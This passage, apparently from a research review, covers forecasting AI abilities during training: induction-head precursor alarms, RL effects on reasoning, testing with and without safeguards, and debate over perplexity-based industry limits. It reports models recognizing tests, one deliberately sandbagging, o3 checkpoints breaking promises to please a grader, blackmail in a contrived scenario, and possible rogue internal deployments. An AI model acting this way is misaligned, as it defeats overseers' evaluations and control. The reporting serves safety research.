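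Howe then kept the rule fixed and tested it on new kinds of runs. The rule was that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. For the first blind test, Howe made the models wider and the repetition less frequent, and the forecast was right in all 10 runs. For the second, Howe replaced the language with a new one, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs. Howe published the rule and the pass mark before training the models, though in a personal repository rather than an independent registry.

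### Why the fixed rule broke

Howe next halved the learning rate, which made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At the slower learning rate, a typical gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, so the ability would appear more than 1,000 steps after the forecast window had closed. The fixed rule had passed the blind tests because neither test changed the pace of training very much.

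The alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the training steps needed for the ability to appear. Across 80 runs with different languages and settings, the median fraction was 0.843, with a range of 0.739 to 0.898. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the alarm step, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36.

| Alarm | Fixed rule | Proportional rule, central forecast | Proportional rule, range |
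|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 2,825 to 3,125 | 2,380 | 2,220 to 2,720 |
| Step 5,000 | 5,825 to 6,125 | 5,950 | 5,550 to 6,800 |
| Step 10,000 | 10,825 to 11,125 | 11,900 | 11,100 to 13,600 |

The two rules give similar windows for an alarm at step 5,000, because the alarms in the original models came at about that step. Their windows don't overlap for an alarm at step 2,000, and barely overlap for one at step 10,000. The proportional rule is less precise, since its window after an alarm at step 5,000 is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300. Its predictions were right in all five runs of a third blind test, which used another new learning rate.

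Howe found the proportional rule by looking back at finished runs, and has no explanation for the fraction, which may differ for another ability or a larger network. If the same fraction did hold, an ability that appeared on day 80 of a 100-day run would set off the alarm on about day 67, leaving nearly two weeks to act. For an ability that appeared on day 10, the alarm would leave only a day and a half.

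### Measuring false alarms

If every run in an experiment eventually gains the ability, the experiment can't produce a false alarm. Even a rule that always raised an alarm at step 1 would have a perfect record and a very long lead time. To measure false alarms, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears.

Howe blocked the ability in 15 models. Ten trained on text without any repetition, so nothing in their training rewarded continuing repeated text. The other five had only one layer, too few for an induction head. Stopping some runs early would be a poorer test, because an alarm in such a run might correctly predict an ability that would have appeared later. None of the 15 models set off the alarm, and in the ten trained without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

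But that language was an easy test, because a model could predict the next token from the current one alone and previous-token heads helped only with repetition. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token also affected what came next, which gave these heads a second use. The alarm now went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed as usual in these runs, but the ability never appeared.

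Requiring both the previous-token head and a partial improvement in copying at the same evaluation fixed this. The partial improvement alone also caused brief false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combined alarm caused none in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that did gain the ability, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs gained it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen this combination before the test, but had to abandon two earlier designs for the language, one because the models couldn't learn it and the other because induction heads didn't form in time.

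Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. If these runs were a random sample of the situations that matter, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a developer watching for 100 abilities, of which five will appear, would get about eight false alarms even if the alarms caught all five. The real uncertainty is larger, because the failure in the second language came from a situation that the first 15 blocked runs did not include.

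Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, with 466 runs, are another reason for caution. One indicator seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs. It was mainly detecting changes Howe had made to the training, not the approach of the ability. Another monitor had few false alarms and gave 10,400 steps of warning under normal training, but it gave no advance warning when the training method changed.

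### Evidence from public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the precursor in five series of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open research models trained by other people. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, but repetition hardly helped the models (0.022 nats). At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage from repetition was 9.7 nats. The smallest model later lost part of the ability, so a developer can't assume that an ability will last once it has appeared.

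The precursor also appeared before the ability in two generations of OLMo models. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 but had not reached the 2-nat threshold, which it passed by 12 billion. OLMo 2 had the precursor but not the ability at 1 billion tokens. The next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion, had both, so the lead could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens.

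These checkpoints support the order of events but can't test the forecast. All five Pythia series had the same batch and context sizes and made the jump in the same interval, as Aoyama and colleagues' equation would suggest. Other researchers have since trained Pythia models with ten different seeds, but those runs have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the jump happens.

### Larger models and other abilities

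*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined abilities that appear later in training, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, each size trained from ten random seeds. One ability was completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the recipient, Mary. The same ability appeared at very different times in runs that differed only in their seeds, and some of the smaller models never gained it. Larger models gained the abilities earlier on average.

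The team then compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. In the later checkpoint, several attention heads had begun to attend mostly to the relevant tokens instead of spreading their attention evenly. The team copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint and left the rest unchanged, which was enough to bring out most of the ability.

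The experiment is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. But the patterns would have given almost no warning, because they appeared at the same time as the ability, to within the 1,000 steps that separated most checkpoints. The team also needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to copy. A developer might be able to copy them from an older model that already had the ability, but the team did not test this.

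The study with the largest models, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers four model families with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple steps, such as producing "RUNNING". The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even across families trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

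In 54 of 76 comparisons, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. A developer could therefore treat success on the parts as a warning that the combined ability may follow, without looking inside the network. The other 22 comparisons are a problem for this approach, because the model could do the combined task before it had passed the test for at least one part.

Liu and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on different tasks. Tasks with similar activations tended to improve at similar times. The team used this similarity and the scores on the other tasks to reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task it had left out. The reconstruction explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the team measured activations only on questions that the model answered correctly, so it could not have reconstructed the curve for a task that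 no checkpoint had yet solved. The method is therefore better suited to filling in a curve than to forecasting a new ability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two other cases in which the internal change came first. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. In a study of factual knowledge, performance plateaued while the attention patterns needed for recall formed, then improved quickly. As in most work in this area, the researchers identified the precursor after training and then looked for it in older checkpoints.

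### How far this is from a frontier model

Howe's blind tests go further than most of this research, but Howe ran them alone on one graphics card, using two-layer networks and an ability whose mechanism researchers had known for years. For cyberattacks or deception, nobody yet knows which internal change to look for. These abilities probably depend on many mechanisms at once, some of which the model would also use for harmless tasks, and Howe's original alarm failed every time in that situation.

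A known precursor may also become unreliable later in the run. The review notes that some induction heads change function, and that the same computation can move from one part of a network to another. In small artificial models, many heads gradually took on part of induction, and their combined effect produced the sharp jump. A developer that watched only the strongest head could miss this gradual change.

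Blocked runs are another obstacle, because a company that trains one frontier model at a time can't afford a second one just to check whether an alarm goes off without the ability. It could instead train smaller models without the data that an ability requires. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on text without dangerous biology could already be used for this. If an alarm for biological knowledge went off in the unfiltered models but not in the filtered ones, that would be useful evidence that the alarm tracks the knowledge. Researchers would first need a candidate precursor, and the attention patterns for recalling facts may be the best place to start.

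## What do tests after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning show that earlier tests miss?

Every method described so far tests a model before post-training is finished. A test of the finished model can measure what post-training adds, such as reliable tool use and long reasoning, and it covers the version that people will use. But post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests and may make it better at recognizing tests, so a late test can miss an ability that an earlier one would have found.

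### How much post-training and deployment add

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained base models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without fine-tuning them first, and compared scores before and after. Their harder test was 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example of what a better scaffold can add. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common software flaw) in a security benchmark, and another team then built a new scaffold for it.

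| What changed | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10% | 19% |
| 16 attempts instead of one | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning and 16 attempts | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10% | 40% |
| New scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% |
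| New scaffold and several attempts | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% |

Giving the base model 16 attempts raised its AIME score more than reinforcement learning did, but someone then has to pick out the correct answer. Picking it out is easy when success is obvious, as it often is with software.

GPT-4 Turbo had the same weights with both scaffolds, so even a test of a finished model can miss most of an ability. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a better way of eliciting abilities can raise a model's score on a warning test and its dangerous ability at the same time, leaving the developer no time to react.

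Reinforcement learning also made the models reason longer. Qwen3-4B wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME problem after training, twice as many as before. It used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. The word is often a sign that a model is rechecking its work.

Agents can gain even more. MiMo-V2.5, for instance, repaired almost twice as many software faults as its base model, though in a different setup. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) reports gains of up to 32 points from reinforcement learning in models that answer questions by searching for information. To find the source of the gain, Selvendran divided the work into reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the query and extracting the final answer. The trained model and its earlier version then worked on each question together, splitting these four functions between them. Selvendran tried all 16 possible splits and calculated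 how much each function added on average when the trained model took it over.

Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formed answers. A tester might be able to get part of that gain from an untrained model by adapting the scaffold.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make them reliable?

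A test during pretraining can find an ability that a base model rarely shows, but not one that reinforcement learning creates later. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not expand models' reasoning capacity. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During another training run, the share of training problems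 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the rare successes. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, it had written at least one sound solution. Base models also gave the trained models' solutions a high probability, although the team checked this on only two problems. The team concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and often narrows the range of problems that a model can solve at all.

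If that were the whole explanation, favoring likely answers without any training might work just as well. Zhang and colleagues tried this with power sampling, which raised MATH-500 scores by 2 to 4 points but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

They then let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised pass@1 on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so this recovered about 90% of the gain from training. The trained model consistently opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same, with no other changes, recovered 35% of the gain.

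Many of the base model's failures thus resulted from a few choices. However, the better choices came from the trained model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the base model could have found them on its own. The combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training reduces the variety of a model's solutions.

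Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a case in which reinforcement learning did produce a new strategy. They created an artificial language of rewriting rules so that they could check every step a model took. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They pretrained a transformer on sequences that applied one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model developed valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

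The pretrained model solved only 14 of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The shortcuts became more common only after about 5,000 training iterations and began to outnumber single steps at around 12,500, so a test early in reinforcement learning would also have missed them.

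The team also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first and then leveled off, because it learned the invalid shortcuts in those attempts along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning can filter out many of the invalid shortcuts because it also uses the failures. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem and n of them succeed, and a certain habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Under GRPO, the widely used method in this experiment, the pressure on the habit has the same sign as

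k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and the habit appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes the habit rarer. Fine-tuning on the successes alone would teach the habit, since half of those examples contain it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to simplify logic circuits. The shortcuts it learned carried over to circuits with different variables. In the string puzzles, though, the pretrained model might have solved more problems with a limit above 256 tokens. The puzzle experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods than that it can solve problems the base model never could.

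*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining data cover heavily.

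Problem difficulty matters because GRPO learns by comparing attempts. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward, so comparing them gives no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which the developer controls the order of problems, can enable a model to do things its base version could not.

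The length of training may also matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study that reported new abilities after prolonged reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, so it may be a poor guide to the largest runs of late 2026, in which reinforcement learning can take more compute than pretraining.

### What the dispute means for tests during pretraining

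If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a developer can estimate the finished model's limits by giving each checkpoint many attempts at each problem. For 120 problems, 256 attempts of about 3,200 tokens each come to roughly 100 million tokens, which is very little compared with pretraining. The developer needs a way to grade the answers automatically. It would also make sense to try several opening words, including those that the developer's previous model learned to use.

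A checkpoint that fails every attempt may still become capable later, either because reinforcement learning creates the ability or because, as in Qu's puzzles, the ability is already present but too rare to show up in a test. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 1,024 attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing a success. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, each training step also used 1,024 attempts, 8 at each of 128 problems. At the same success rate, a thousand such steps would produce about 100 successes, enough for training to start building on them.

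Repeated attempts are probably most informative for skills that pretraining covers well, such as writing short programs. They are less reassuring for long cyberattacks, because pretraining text contains fewer complete records of such work and developers often train agents at length on related software engineering tasks.

Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can add abilities. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled version solved considerably more problems even when both had many attempts at each one. A developer that plans to use distillation therefore can't treat the base model's pass@k as a limit on what the distilled model could solve. Testing the stronger model would give a better idea of what the distilled model might learn.

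### What a finished model can hide

Refusal training lowers a model's score on dangerous tasks without necessarily removing the ability to do them. Suppose a model could complete 60% of the dangerous tasks in a test but refuses 90% of the requests. If it completes the remaining requests at the same 60% rate, it scores 6%. Anyone who obtained the weights and removed the refusals would have a model that succeeds ten times as often as it did in the test.

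For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies test models both with and without safeguards. A version without safeguards may never exist during training, because developers often teach abilities and refusals together. In that case, the developer has to build a "helpful-only" model, which tries to fulfill every request.

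The two results inform different decisions. If the helpful-only model can do something dangerous but the safeguarded version reliably refuses, the developer might offer the model through a monitored service but should not publish its weights. If the helpful-only model lacks the ability, weak refusals are less urgent, but the developer should still fix them before training a stronger model.

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that few companies reported tests of their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not report equivalent results for the version with safeguards. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its tested models as "without guardrails", but these still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards.

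Base models have usually had little refusal training, so tests during pretraining largely avoid the problem of refusals. This partly makes up for the difficulty of getting a base model to follow the test format.

A finished model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, identified a task as a test and chose the option they expected the testers to prefer. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the behavior is. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have.

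Fine-tuning on worked examples may bring out an ability that a model is holding back. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if people can supply the examples, which they can't do for an attack that nobody has thought of. Earlier checkpoints are probably less likely to recognize a test, but developers can't assume this, because pretraining data increasingly include instructions and agent records.

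Testers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it has recognized that it is being tested. Strong reinforcement learning can make that reasoning harder to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Højmark and colleagues don't use written reasoning as their main measure because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

### Testing successive versions during post-training

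Developers can save and test checkpoints during reinforcement learning, as they can during pretraining. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a run that trained only for ability. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differed from the public model.

The team tested whether o3 followed the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, even when its developers wanted something else. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt could have signaled to the model that it was being tested, so the researchers instead fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a coding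 task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 samples, so chance can't explain a change this large. The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied from test to test. Neither a test at the end of pretraining nor one that measured only coding ability would have detected this change.

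These results come from a single training run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training recipe, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect and that developers need to test their own models for it.

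Anthropic has also examined intermediate versions of Claude Opus 4.8. In its account, cited by Højmark and colleagues, snapshots from early in training guessed what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. It already showed negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly artificial scenario. The date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher model that had written the fine-tuning answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the behavior, but leaving those prompts out did not. A developer that tested Gemini only after reinforcement learning could easily have blamed the wrong stage.

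Geodesic, a research group, focuses on the same point in training, after pretraining and the first fine-tuning but before heavy reinforcement learning. One reason is that reinforcement learning can have a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a behavior that is already common appears in more attempts and so has more chances to be rewarded. A developer who found an unwanted habit at this point would have a chance to correct it before training made it more common.

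Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied how such habits spread. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning setups.

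The GRPO formula above illustrates such a pressure. Suppose again that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and that the model tries to please the grader in 3 of the successes and 3 of the 12 failures. Subtracting the share of failures with this behavior from the share of successes with it gives 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, so training makes the behavior more common although nobody intended to reward it. A developer that measured these pressures during a run might see which traits were likely to grow before they were common enough for tests to detect clearly.

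Abilities may also be partly predictable during reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training methods. Nearly all of the improvement in reasoning came from changes along a single direction in each weight matrix, and those changes progressed in roughly a straight line. Extending that line from early checkpoints sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance.

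A developer could use the same method to build and test a rough preview of the finished model. But the method might miss abilities that develop late, such as the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, which hardly appeared in the first 5,000 iterations.

Outside evaluators have begun to test models that companies use only internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Tests of released models alone could not have supported this conclusion about the internal ones, but the companies were already using the internal models when METR tested them.

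### Early and late tests compared

The table compares tests on pretraining checkpoints with tests on a finished model before release.

| | During pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Knowledge and partial skills, plus some of what post-training could bring out if testers use many attempts or short fine-tuning | What the model can do with tools, long reasoning and a particular scaffold, and how it tends to behave |
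| Cost | Well under 1% of training compute for simple question sets, but over 20% for heavy fine-tuning at a dozen checkpoints | Days for benchmarks and up to a few weeks for expert tasks, with studies of human participants the most expensive |
| Typical reason for missing an ability | The model gets the format wrong, succeeds too rarely, or has yet to learn the skill | The model refuses or recognizes the test, or the scaffold is poor |
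| Typical false alarm | The score rises by chance, or a forecast ability never appears | The model has memorized the answers, or a test score overstates its use in a real attack |
| Decisions still open | Changing the remaining data, improving security before the model becomes dangerous, pausing the run, and planning post-training differently | Adding safeguards, repeating part of post-training, restricting access, and delaying or canceling release |
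| What is too late | Keeping the model from learning data it has already seen, unless the developer returns to an older checkpoint | Changing the pretraining data without a new run, and preventing thefts or internal accidents that have already happened |

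## Could pretraining loss set a shared limit on AI development?

Developers mostly use pretraining loss to manage their own training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants them to use it to slow down the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, he proposed that AI companies compare their base models by log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

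### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limit

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. He thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and that surprising new abilities therefore come mainly from better compression. He also distrusts ordinary benchmarks. He told MIT Technology Review that they are open to interpretation and that developers can game them, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

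OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has used code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. It has now published the results for 13 models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token (e to the power of minus the loss).

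| Model | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. If the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, a given stretch of 100 tokens becomes about 400 times as probable (e⁶).

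David Manheim quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and how to challenge each other's safety cases.

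Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He expects current auditing methods to get worse in the same period, and models to become more aware of tests and training. The window is an extrapolation from recent progress. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds in research models, but only for abilities those models had already shown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution set at a somewhat arbitrary number.

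### Why the loss began to fall faster

Two days after OpenAI published its data, METR fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. With only 13 models, the ratio depends a good deal on how the lines are drawn. A Swedish summary of METR's work, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times.

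The new rate would leave less time to agree on a limit. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

Mowshowitz takes the curve as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the Spud model, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw thinks other explanations need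 to improve on this one and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. This would help show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

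The bend could also be partly an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. The best evidence against this second concern is Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), which measured the loss of models with public weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three kinds of text gave much the same overall results, but the study did not use OpenAI's models or OpenAI's code.

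Anthropic's curve, published on December 4, gives some independent support for a real acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, but it could explain why OpenAI's curve bends so much more sharply, so both explanations could be partly true.

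### Why capability scores show no matching jump

If the loss measures intelligence, a sharp bend in it should also appear in other measures of capability. METR looked for one in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index, which each combine many benchmarks into a single score, and found none at the corresponding time.

In a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarizes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that one reason is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Both indexes let models use tokens flexibly, so progress in reasoning can raise the scores while the base model's loss barely changes. The loss can't reflect this progress because a base model predicts each token of a fixed text directly. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce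 perplexity.

If better reasoning added 10 points a year to an index before 2026 and better pretraining added 5, and the two amounts then swapped, the index would keep rising by 15 points a year while the slope of the pretraining loss changed sharply. METR offers its explanation as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

The history of the ECI fits it fairly well. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later there. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024, so a developer that watched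 only the loss would have missed the largest change in the company's rate of progress up to that point.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main concern is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build stronger successors unsupervised. He argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit meant to prevent this: it misses what reinforcement learning adds, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them toward riskier training.

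For the first drawback, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

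The table also gives some support to Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Loss seems to predict scores reasonably well when post-training is similar, which fits the earlier research on models trained on the same data. But by late 2026, developers can't assume that post-training is similar.

Kaplan's third drawback follows from the first. If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues provides some evidence for this concern, because a model became much more likely to break a promise to please its grader as reinforcement learning went on. Strong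 reinforcement learning can also make written reasoning harder to read, and Pachocki's milestone depends on better ways to monitor models. A limit on loss alone could therefore delay the milestone that would allow developers to lift the limit.

### The tokenizer problem

Manheim objects that a fixed limit on loss could be unfair. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to the limit.

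Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average four bytes. Its loss per byte is 0.90/4 = 0.225. If a second model predicts the text equally well but its tokens average three bytes, its loss per token is 0.225 × 3 = 0.675.

| Average bytes per token | Loss per token, with identical prediction of the text | Equivalent of a 0.70 limit at four bytes |
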